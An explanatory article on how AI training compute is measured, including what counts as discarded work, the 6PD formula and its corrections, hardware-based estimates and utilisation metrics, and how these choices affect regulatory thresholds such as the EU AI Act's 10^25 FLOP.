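# Measuring the compute used in AI training runs, including work that is discarded

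## What a training run computes and where work is lost

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips do to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute has grown enormously since the 1950s. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, at about 700,000 FLOP and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

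A total for the computation used to train a model means little without a rule for what to count. Chips repeat some calculations to save memory, and when a crash wipes out the latest part of a run, they do it again. Developers also have models write millions of practice answers and keep only some of them, train helper models, and start runs that they later abandon. Much of this work leaves no direct trace in the finished model, and two careful people can get different totals, without either making a mistake, because they include different parts of it.

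### Operations and speed

FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a rated peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to *Estimation*, the method notes for the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak. At that level, an A100 would perform roughly 0.6 to 0.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

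The number of FLOP in a training run depends partly on counting conventions. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

### One training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. Each step takes a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position, and a formula combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers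 the loss.

The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass requires twice as many. The parameter update adds very little because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. The total, about six FLOP per parameter per token, is the basis of the most common formula for training compute.

Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI with published weights, is a convenient example because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers almost every kind of work in a training project. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only 23.4 billion parameters are used to process any one token. The forward pass therefore takes about 47 billion FLOP per token, and the backward pass takes about 94 billion. Each step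 of Beam's first training stage covered some 50 million tokens and took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the stage needed around 473,000 steps.

### The stages of a run

Developers train a current language model in several stages, and each later stage starts from weights that an earlier one produced. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which was 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam. Mid-training is much the same but uses a smaller, more selective mixture of text. Reflection AI used it first to add material on science and programming, and then to increase the length of the documents Beam can handle.

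Supervised fine-tuning follows, in which the model imitates examples of good responses. Reflection AI kept this stage short and used it mainly to teach formats, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, called a rollout, and the update makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Producing rollouts takes only forward passes, but it takes many of them. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate text for every chip that updated the weights. It trained two specialised versions of Beam, one for practical tasks and one for safe conduct, and merged their abilities through distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token.

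The later stages of training have come to take a larger share of compute. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew apart from one small robotics model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, cited an estimate that the later stages took 20% of the total compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, while its main reinforcement-learning campaign used about 10,500 chips of the same type for roughly four weeks, more than twice the chip time. Chip time does not convert directly into FLOP, because the two kinds of work keep the hardware busy to different degrees, but the later stages of a run like this one are too large to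 ignore.

### Checkpoints, failures and rollbacks

A run on thousands of chips will have hardware faults. Reflection AI's list of causes includes power failures, broken network cards, memory errors and login credentials that expired mid-run. To limit how much work is lost, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue: the weights, the internal state of the optimiser and the position in the training data. Beam's pre-training checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, and the program saved one every 250 steps.

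Suppose the last checkpoint was saved at step 1,000 and a chip fails at step 1,249. The program returns to step 1,000, which is called a rollback, and the chips recompute the 249 lost steps. The chips did execute those steps the first time, but the resulting weights no longer exist. With Beam's figures, a crash just before the next checkpoint would discard about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about ten minutes of work for the whole cluster and about 0.05% of pre-training. Engineers sometimes also roll a run back on purpose, for instance when the loss jumps suddenly and does not settle.

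A crash also loses time in other ways. Beam's pre-training went through 103 recoveries, and the median wait until the first new step was 9.7 minutes, during which the system detected the fault, found replacement machines and reloaded the program. The cluster then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. The chips ran no training steps during the wait, and the slower steps they ran afterwards still contributed to the model, so the rolled-back steps are the only discarded computation.

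Work is lost differently in reinforcement learning. Reflection AI saved a checkpoint every two steps at this stage, so a failure of the training machines could lose at most two steps. Only about 16% of failures were in those machines. When a machine that generated text broke down, the updates already made to the weights were safe, but unfinished rollouts on that machine had to start again from the original prompt.

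### Seven kinds of work

Everything that chips compute in the course of such a project fits into a list of seven items.

- (a) Retained steps. These are the training steps that lie on the path to the final weights. If a run rolled back and repeated a stretch, only the repetition belongs here.
- (b) Recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, and storing them takes up scarce memory. A developer can have the chips delete the values and calculate them a second time. Reflection AI did without this in pre-training but used it fully in reinforcement learning, where the texts were long. A full repeat of the forward pass raises six FLOP per parameter and token to about eight, with no intended effect on the resulting weights.
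- (c) Rolled-back steps. Chips executed them after the last checkpoint before a failure, and the rollback erased their effect.
- (d) Generated data and rollouts that developers filter out. Reflection AI discarded every rollout that overran its deadline, and it dropped synthetic training examples that failed their checks and resisted repair. Ordinary web text is a different case. Deduplication and filtering cut Reflection AI's pool of mostly English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, but the company had collected that text and not generated it, so it threw away a great deal of data and comparatively little computation.
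- (e) Teacher and reward models. A teacher supplies answers or probabilities for another model to imitate, and a reward model or judge scores rollouts. Both cost compute twice, once to train and again every time they run. Beam's teachers were the two specialised versions of Beam itself, and a separate judge model reviewed rollouts that had passed the automatic tests. Developers differ a good deal on this item: Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models, although that statement leaves room for teachers and judges of its own.
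- (f) Abandoned branches and failed runs. Any checkpoint can serve as the start of more than one continuation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes model variants that resume from the checkpoint just before the last phase of pre-training and replace that phase with another. For the smaller model the original ending took about 5,000 steps and the replacement 14,585. The original ending contributes nothing to the variant's weights, yet it is retained work for a model that ends with it, so whether a branch counts as abandoned depends on which model one is asking about.
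- (g) Experiments and evaluations. Before the final run, Reflection AI tested every proposed change to its pre-training recipe on a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Evaluations consist of forward passes on test questions. They leave the weights alone but inform the decisions that developers take next.

Discarded work is computation that the chips performed but whose direct result is not in the final weights. Rolled-back steps, filtered rollouts and abandoned branches are the clear cases. Discarded work can still be useful, since developers can learn from a failed run what to change in the next one.

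Idle time is separate from discarded work. Chips waiting for a restart cost as much to rent as chips that are calculating, but they produce no training FLOP. Published figures often combine the two. Reflection AI reports that goodput, its measure of productive time, was 77% for all of Beam's pre-training. The other 23% includes lost steps, waits after crashes, and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Treating it as 23% of the FLOP would greatly overstate the discarded work.

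### Two meanings of "effective compute"

In discussions of wasted work in training, "effective compute" sometimes means the useful part of a run, the work left after subtracting what the chips repeated or threw away. This section is about that quantity, which can never exceed the total work the chips executed.

In forecasting and in some companies' safety policies, "effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler define it as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements. Suppose an older recipe needs 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a run with a newer recipe reaches it after executing 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer run then has an effective compute of 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP relative to the older recipe. Reflection AI measured an average gain of this size, a factor of 1.35, on its ladder of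 small models when it sorted web text by quality with its own classifier instead of a widely used open one.

The adjusted figure measures how much performance the compute produced by the standard of an older method. It does not count the steps destroyed by a crash. It also depends on the performance metric, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which metric to use.

### Why the count matters, and five ways to make it

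Laws impose duties based on these totals. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Yet Erben and colleagues find no standard method of measurement that works across different architectures and ways of training. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is true for models far above or below a threshold, but for a model close to one, a decision about a single item on the list can determine whether the duties apply.

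*Please Report Your Compute* recommends the FLOP of the final training run as the primary figure, but notes in a footnote that including earlier experiments and tuning would be more rigorous, though harder. There are five main rules for what to count. The narrowest counts the arithmetic required by the finished model's architecture and training tokens, excluding recomputation. A hardware count includes every operation the chips executed during the run, including recomputation and steps later erased by a rollback. A developer can also count only the retained steps, on the grounds that no other steps lead to the final weights. A wider rule counts all compute that contributed to the model's capability, including compute used by a teacher model or by a model that wrote training data. The widest covers the whole development project, including failed runs and the small experiments that came before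 the final run.

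## Counting the arithmetic the finished model required

Under the narrowest of the five rules, a model's training compute is only the arithmetic that its architecture and training tokens require. Anyone who knows both can calculate the total, before the run starts or years afterwards. People who favour this rule usually care about compute because it helps predict what a model can do. They leave out calculations repeated to save memory, which do not improve the model, and branches that the developer discards, which in their view do not improve it either.

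### Where the factor of six comes from

The usual formula is

C = 6PD

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for the transformer, the architecture on which nearly all current language models rest.

Most of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each parameter in a matrix requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. In Beam the list is 5,120 numbers long. A square matrix of that width has 26.2 million parameters, so it takes 52.4 million FLOP per token in the forward pass.

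The backward pass calculates how a small change in each of the matrix's parameters would affect the loss, which the optimiser needs. It also calculates the effect of a small change in each of the matrix's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own backward pass. Each calculation takes a multiplication as large as the forward one, so the two passes together require 157 million FLOP per token for this matrix, or six per parameter. The same ratio holds for every other matrix, which gives 6P per token and 6PD for the run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, derives the factor of six in the same way, multiplying two operations per parameter by three to include the backward pass.

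The formula treats a model as if it consisted only of these multiplications. It leaves out several small operations, such as rescaling numbers between layers, which hardly affect the total. The table of word vectors at the model's input can matter more, because it contains many parameters but the program only looks up rows in it, without multiplying. Kaplan and colleagues therefore excluded such tables from P, and found that their results followed much cleaner trends when they did.

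Counting the lookup tables can make a large difference in a small model. The original transformer of 2017 had about 210 million parameters, 62 million of them in lookup tables. Epoch AI adds up its compute layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Using all the parameters in 6PD gives 9.5 × 10^18, more than a third too high, while leaving out the lookup tables gives a close 6.8 × 10^18. Beam has an input table and an output table of about 0.78 billion parameters each. Reflection AI counts the output table, which the model does use in multiplication, and omits the input table. Including or excluding one table in the count would change Beam's total by about 3%.

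### Attention over long texts

Attention is the only omission that can become serious. In an attention layer, the model compares each token with the tokens before it and draws information from the relevant ones. These comparisons multiply numbers derived from the tokens by each other rather than by parameters, so P does not account for this arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic per token also grows with the length of the text.

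*CWM* (2025), the report on an openly released model for writing code, gives a clear derivation. Take a text of S tokens and a model with L layers of width d. Each layer does two large multiplications: one produces a score for every pair of tokens, and the other uses the scores to form weighted sums. Each takes 2S²d FLOP in the forward pass and 4S²d in the backward pass, so the two together take 12S²d. A language model only looks backwards, at earlier tokens, so half of the pairs drop out and 6S²d remains. Dividing by the S tokens and multiplying by the L layers gives 6SdL FLOP per token. The corrected formula is

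C = 6(P + SdL)D

According to Kaplan and colleagues, P is roughly 12Ld² in a standard transformer, so attention increases the simple formula's total by a fraction of S/(12d). For a model with a width d of 5,120, that increase is under 2% with texts of 1,024 tokens and about 13% with texts of 8,192. With texts of 131,072 tokens, attention takes about twice as much arithmetic as everything else combined. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because most of their runs used texts of 1,024 tokens.

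*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts all the pairs instead of half of them and gets a share of S/6d, twice the share that halving gives. Halving is the better choice under the narrowest rule, because the finished model doesn't use the scores for the other half, even if a program computes and then masks them.

Real models often need a smaller correction than one would expect from their longest training texts. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They recommend the simple formula for most cases and a more detailed one if training shifts mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

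Reflection AI's count of the arithmetic in Beam's pre-training leaves out attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, which it estimates at about 2%. The share is small because five out of every six layers compare each token with only the previous 512, and the model does not compare tokens from different documents that share a sequence. If every layer had compared each token with all the earlier ones in the 16,384-token sequences, attention would have added about 22% to the count.

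The definition of model size can change a study's conclusions. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested a definition that includes the compute used for attention in the parameter count. At the compute scale of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models, the predicted best size was about 16 billion parameters larger than under the usual definition. The experiments could not determine which definition predicts better.

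### Active parameters and Beam's total

In a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters. In 49 of Beam's 52 layers there are 256 experts, of which each token passes through eight. The parameters of the other 248 take part in no multiplication for that token, so they cost no arithmetic. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, Beam's pre-training comes to

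C = 6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding attention raises this to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using all 501.3 billion parameters by mistake would give 7.2 × 10^25, which is 21 times as much and seven times the threshold. Neither figure includes mid-training or reinforcement learning.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The formula does not specify what a company should report. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute sets out principles for deciding what to report, and most of them follow the narrowest rule.

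The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies whose models a compute threshold would regulate. According to its *Our mission* page, member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, though it describes itself as a non-profit for safety and security that does no lobbying. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that a firm must show it can develop frontier models, or deploy them at scale, to join. The Forum therefore has close knowledge of how large runs work, but its members have a stake in low totals and light reporting, so it is better to examine its reasons than to rely on its authority.

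The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. It grants that the workload on the chip may differ. An 8-bit operation is typically about twice as fast as a 16-bit one, which could be a reason to count it as half. But Erben and colleagues also write that, at the same FLOP count, differences in precision lead to only marginal differences in capability. Equal counting is also practical, because a single step of Beam's training mixes 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Nor does it favour the companies, since a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do up to twice as many operations in the same chip time, and its reported total rises accordingly. The claim that precision has little effect on capability is based on the formats in use today, and researchers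 would have to check it again if developers moved to much less precise numbers.

The Forum excludes recomputation from the total, reasoning that the extra operations reproduce information the chips could have kept in memory and add nothing to the model's capability. This is its most convincing exclusion, because two developers who trained identical models on the same data, one with more memory than the other, would get the same figure only if recomputation were left out.

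The Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But a discarded branch can shape the final model without contributing any weights, since a developer may choose a learning rate or data mixture based on what the branch revealed. Critics also object that such exclusions make compute counts easier to game.

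The Forum counts a system made of several models as one model if the parts have trained together. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains the combination further, the Forum adds up the compute from all of that training. A chat model with a separate safety filter counts as two models, each with its own total.

The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring lookup tables and the small networks that choose experts. Leaving out attention would stay within that limit for Beam, where it accounts for 2% of the total, but not for Llama 3.1 405B, where it accounts for about 6%. A company that follows the Forum's advice therefore cannot always rely on the simple formula, 6PD.

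The last principle is more about reporting than measurement. Developers often make many variants of one base model, and several may exceed a threshold. The Forum proposes that the developer report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be very expensive and reveal little more. The developer may choose the best variant using public or private benchmarks or its overall judgement. This reduces the expense but lets the developer decide which variant to report to the regulator. A variant with lower average scores could still be more dangerous in a particular field, and the Forum lets the developer decide whether to report any others.

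### The case for the narrow count

The count is easy to reproduce, though it is not exact. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), a comparison of models trained on chemical data, uses 6PD instead of measured chip time because implementations differ and the formula puts all the experiments on one scale. For Gopher, DeepMind first published 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and later 6.3 × 10^23, 9% more, using a slightly more accurate calculation. A reader can trace such a difference to particular terms in the two calculations, which is rarely possible when two measurements of chip time differ.

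The quality of the hardware does not affect the count either. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single cells, notes about its own estimate that using more chips can change how long training takes but not the number of operations. A slow network or a badly tuned program can also lengthen training without changing the count. If a threshold is meant to track what a model can do, poor engineering should not make the model look more capable.

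The strongest argument for this count is its link to scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to compute calculated as 6PD, where D is the batch size times the number of steps. They found that loss is proportional to C^−0.050 when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. If they had included recomputation, the compute counted for some runs would have risen by up to a third with no change in loss, making the relationship harder to see.

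Details of the formula seem to matter little for this purpose. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared 6PD with a full count, including attention and lookup tables, for six models. The full count ranged from 0.99 times 6PD for the largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, to 1.10 times for one with 305 million. The paper concluded that the differences did not affect its analysis.

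The same work shows why equal compute does not guarantee equal performance. The researchers trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan and colleagues' results recommended. The other had 2.80 billion, so the same compute allowed it to train on far more text, and it performed better. Scaling laws put 6PD on the horizontal axis, but a model's performance also depends on how its developer used that compute.

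Scaling laws describe pre-training, so they strongly support the narrow count for that stage but give much weaker support to a single total for all stages. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that post-training may yield more capability per FLOP than pre-training. If that continues at larger scales, the sum of pre-training and post-training compute will predict capability less and less well.

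### Why Epoch AI prefers to count operations

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models whose developers never published it. It can count operations from the architecture and the training data, or multiply chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieved. It counts operations when it has enough information, because developers often do not report utilisation and Epoch AI then has to assume a value.

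Beam shows how much that assumption can change the estimate. Its pre-training occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, and Reflection AI gives their peak speed as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. With the usual utilisation of 30 to 50%, the estimate would be between 7.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is two to four times the count from 6PD, and the upper end exceeds the EU threshold. Reflection AI reports that the chips averaged 18% of peak while running steps and spent 77% of the time on productive steps. With these figures, the hardware method gives about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within a tenth of the 6PD count. The method can therefore mislead outsiders unless the developer discloses how the run went.

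The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls the formula more precise and often preferable, but accepts chip time multiplied by peak speed as a valid alternative, for instance as a first check on which models need closer attention. Without adjusting for utilisation, that product would be 2.6 × 10^25 for Beam, nearly eight times the operation count, which makes it a cautious screening method.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because a company may regard its dataset size and architectural details as trade secrets, while a computing provider can confirm roughly how many chips the company used and for how long. Their disagreement with Epoch AI is limited, since Epoch AI's preference applies only where the data are available.

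### Which tokens belong in D

D is the number of tokens the model trained on, including repeats. Reflection AI had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and trained Beam on them 1.73 times on average, repeating code more often than web text. Counting only the distinct tokens would give 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low because each repeat takes as much arithmetic as the first pass.

Rollbacks are harder to count. When a run falls back from step 1,249 to its checkpoint at step 1,000, the chips process the 249 lost batches twice. The narrowest rule counts those batches once, because the final weights needed only one pass. Common definitions are less clear. Erben and colleagues describe D as the number of training tokens "processed", which could cover both passes. The Forum's brief does not mention crashes, although its reason for excluding discarded branches applies equally to them. If engineers roll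 back on purpose and skip the batches that destabilized the run, those batches are not counted in D, even though the chips processed them.

A developer has to say which log its token count comes from. Reflection AI separately tracks the batches a run consumed, the updates it made and the work represented in the final chain of checkpoints. For Beam's pre-training, the choice of log makes a modest difference. Even if each of the 103 recoveries had repeated a full checkpoint interval of 250 steps, the repeated work would be about 5% of the total. If the crashes fell at random between checkpoints, it would be about half that.

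Generated text causes a larger problem, because the factor of six covers only a forward and a backward pass over an existing token, and in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the tokens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to play chess and used the standard formula for pre-training and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they counted ten FLOP per parameter per rollout token: two to generate it, six to train on it, and two for a reference model, a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Without the reference model the figure is eight. Applying 6PD to this stage would miss between a quarter and two fifths of the arithmetic, and more if the developer discards rollouts before the update, since those never enter D.

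This omission is hard to defend on the rule's own terms. Recomputation is optional, but a model cannot learn from rollouts that nobody generated, so the finished model required the arithmetic used to generate at least the rollouts that went into an update. The Forum's brief gives no principle for counting that arithmetic. Erben and colleagues built on the brief by adding a category for computation that depends on the current state of the model, with reinforcement-learning loops as an example. A developer can make the same correction by using a multiplier of eight or ten instead of six for this stage, but then it also has to report how many tokens the model generated, which can't be determined from the architecture or the training set.

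## Counting what the hardware executed

A chip that generates a rollout performs arithmetic whether or not anyone logs the tokens. A hardware count therefore starts from the machines. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI developed in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on the V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and reached 30% of that peak. The product is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

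In this estimate, only the chip type and chip time came from OpenAI's records. The other inputs were informed guesses. Most errors in hardware counts come from U and H.

### What utilisation measures

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the arithmetic that the model required each second, divided by the chips' peak speed. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) is the same ratio for all the arithmetic that the chips executed. A hardware count requires HFU, because the formula then gives executed FLOP. Using MFU gives model FLOP, the quantity that 6PD estimates.

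An estimate that uses MFU is often just 6PD in another form. Developers usually calculate MFU from the speed of training:

MFU = 6P × (tokens per second) / (N × H)

Multiplying this by N × L × H cancels the number of chips and their peak speed, leaving 6P times the tokens per second times the length of the run, which is 6PD. The result can't be used to detect recomputation or to check the token count independently. A developer who knows which passes the program repeats can calculate HFU in a similar way, for instance with eight operations per parameter instead of six.

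Monitoring tools show another percentage, usually called "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time the chip was running any program. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most developers train on.) A chip that spends most of each second waiting for data from memory can still show 100%. Erben and colleagues point out that the percentage also doesn't distinguish between two programs sharing a chip, even if one is training with 16-bit numbers and the other is generating text with 8-bit numbers.

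Published figures from one run show how far apart the three percentages can be. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.86-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each to test whether removing certain biology texts from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. They report about 15,632 Nvidia H100 chip-hours per run. The chips averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, compared with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

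| Value used for U | What it measures | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Model FLOP as a share of peak (MFU) | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 56% | Executed FLOP as a share of peak (HFU) | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 100% | Time in which the chip was busy (assumed reading) | 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

O'Brien and colleagues call the 56% MFU, but by the definitions used here it is HFU, because it counts recomputation. At 558 trillion FLOP/s, 15,632 hours of chip time gives 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches their total for the run, including recomputation. The match does not confirm the total, because they appear to have derived the chip time from it.

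In the same project, the utilisation figure for training does not apply to filtering. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 hours of chip time, 18% as much as a training run. At the training run's 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that would be 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, but O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filter used only 7.7 × 10^19, about 75 times less. Part of the reason is that filtering began with a keyword search on ordinary processors. A developer should therefore measure U separately for each stage, including reinforcement learning.

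European guidance has not fully settled the meaning of U. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a hardware-based approach as one way to estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues drafted more detailed instructions for the EU, which are not the Commission's position. These instructions define the utilisation rate as the "percentage of theoretical peak performance achieved", which fits both MFU and HFU. Elsewhere in their study, they explain utilisation as MFU, but their list of records for verification includes utilisation logs as well as MFU.

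The ambiguity also affects the total that Erben and colleagues recommend. They take the harmonic mean of 6PD and the hardware estimate, which leans towards the smaller number. For the O'Brien run, combining 6PD with a hardware estimate based on HFU gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is neither the arithmetic the model required nor the arithmetic the chips executed. Averaging makes sense when two methods estimate the same quantity with different errors, and here that requires basing the hardware estimate on MFU.

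### How much recomputation adds

Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which raises the total by a third, from 6PD to about 8PD. Engineers call this technique activation checkpointing, but it is unrelated to the saved checkpoints that a run resumes from after a crash.

Many programs repeat only part of the forward pass. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that can repeat every layer, only selected layers, or only the attention part of a layer. If the chips repeat a fraction r of the forward arithmetic, the total is roughly (6 + 2r)PD. Repeating half the layers would give about 7PD.

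O'Brien and colleagues report 8.32PD for their runs, 39% more than 6PD, and attribute most of the excess to activation checkpointing. However, their explanation mistakenly puts the backward pass at 2PD, the same as the forward pass. Adding a repeated forward pass would then give a total of only 6PD. With the correct 4PD for the backward pass, the total is 8PD, which leaves 0.32PD to explain.

Attention is about the right size to account for the rest. The model has 32 layers of width 4,096 and was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, so the correction for attention, SdL, is 3.9% of P, which raises 8PD to 8.31PD. The match is this close partly by luck, because P includes a lookup table that needs no multiplication. Still, the figure is what one would expect from full recomputation, without any unusual source of extra work.

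Tao and colleagues measured the effects of recomputation by training a small eight-layer test model on four Nvidia B300 chips, once with all the intermediate values kept in memory and once with every layer recomputed. Recomputation doubled the number of forward passes through a layer from 64 to 128 per training step on each chip. It reduced peak memory use from 103.0 to 76.9 gibibytes and speed from 54,680 to 43,220 tokens per second per chip.

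Each token therefore took 26.5% longer, less than the 33% the formula gives. One likely reason is that the program stops repeating a layer as soon as it has the values the backward pass needs. The arithmetic outside the layers, such as the final multiplication that produces the predictions, also runs only once. But the chips had to send tokens to one another a second time, which added time but almost no FLOP. The extra time is therefore only a rough guide to how many operations recomputation added.

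In this test MFU fell by 21%, in line with tokens per second. HFU would have risen by about 5% if the repeated passes added a full third to the arithmetic. Because HFU can rise while training slows down, MFU is the better guide for an engineer who wants to train a model quickly. HFU is a better measure of how much the chips computed, since it counts the repeated passes.

A hardware count includes padding as well as recomputation. In a mixture-of-experts model, different experts receive different numbers of tokens. Some programs pad the smaller batches with blank entries to make them all the same size, and the chips multiply the blanks along with the real tokens. The software that Tao and colleagues describe avoids most of this padding. When a program does pad, the extra operations belong in the executed total even though the model didn't need them.

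### Choosing the peak speed

H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several peak speeds for the same chip. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if half the weights in each small group are zero. The data sheet gives a "sparse" peak for that case, twice as high as the "dense" peak for ordinary matrices. Most training runs don't use this feature, so an estimate based on the sparse peak counts twice as many operations as the chips performed. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since the experts they select use ordinary dense matrices.

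The number format matters as much, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and Epoch AI considers that these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

When models with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format. This may overstate the total, but they would rather have a regulator look at a model unnecessarily than miss one.

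Multiplying H by U gives the speed that the chips achieved only if U was calculated from the same peak H. O'Brien and colleagues compare their 558 trillion FLOP/s with both the H100's data-sheet peak of 989 trillion, which gives 56%, and an independent estimate of the most that the chip can reach in practice, 794.5 trillion, which gives 70%. Multiplying 70% by the data-sheet peak would overstate the executed work by about a quarter.

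Tao and colleagues show how to avoid this kind of error by defining utilisation explicitly. They divide useful model arithmetic by the B300's dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, even for runs that use 8-bit numbers. Their 1.2-trillion-parameter model, trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, reached 858 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38.1% utilisation. A reader who applied the 38.1% to an 8-bit peak twice as high would get 1,715 trillion FLOP/s, double the real figure.

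They also state next to each result whether the run used recomputation, so a reader can convert useful work into executed work. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model recomputed every layer, so its chips executed up to a third more FLOP/s than reported, or around 1,140 trillion. That is an HFU of about 51% against the same peak.

### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

The two main methods can be used to check each other when enough data are available. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, 6PD gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,384 H100s, whose combined dense 16-bit peak is 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that peak, the cluster would have needed 27 days, or 10.7 million chip-hours, for this computation.

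No real run reaches full speed. At the 20 to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the run would have taken 45 to 136 days. They say leading training runs usually last two to four months, so the total is plausible. However, the test is weak, because a total half or twice the size would also have passed.

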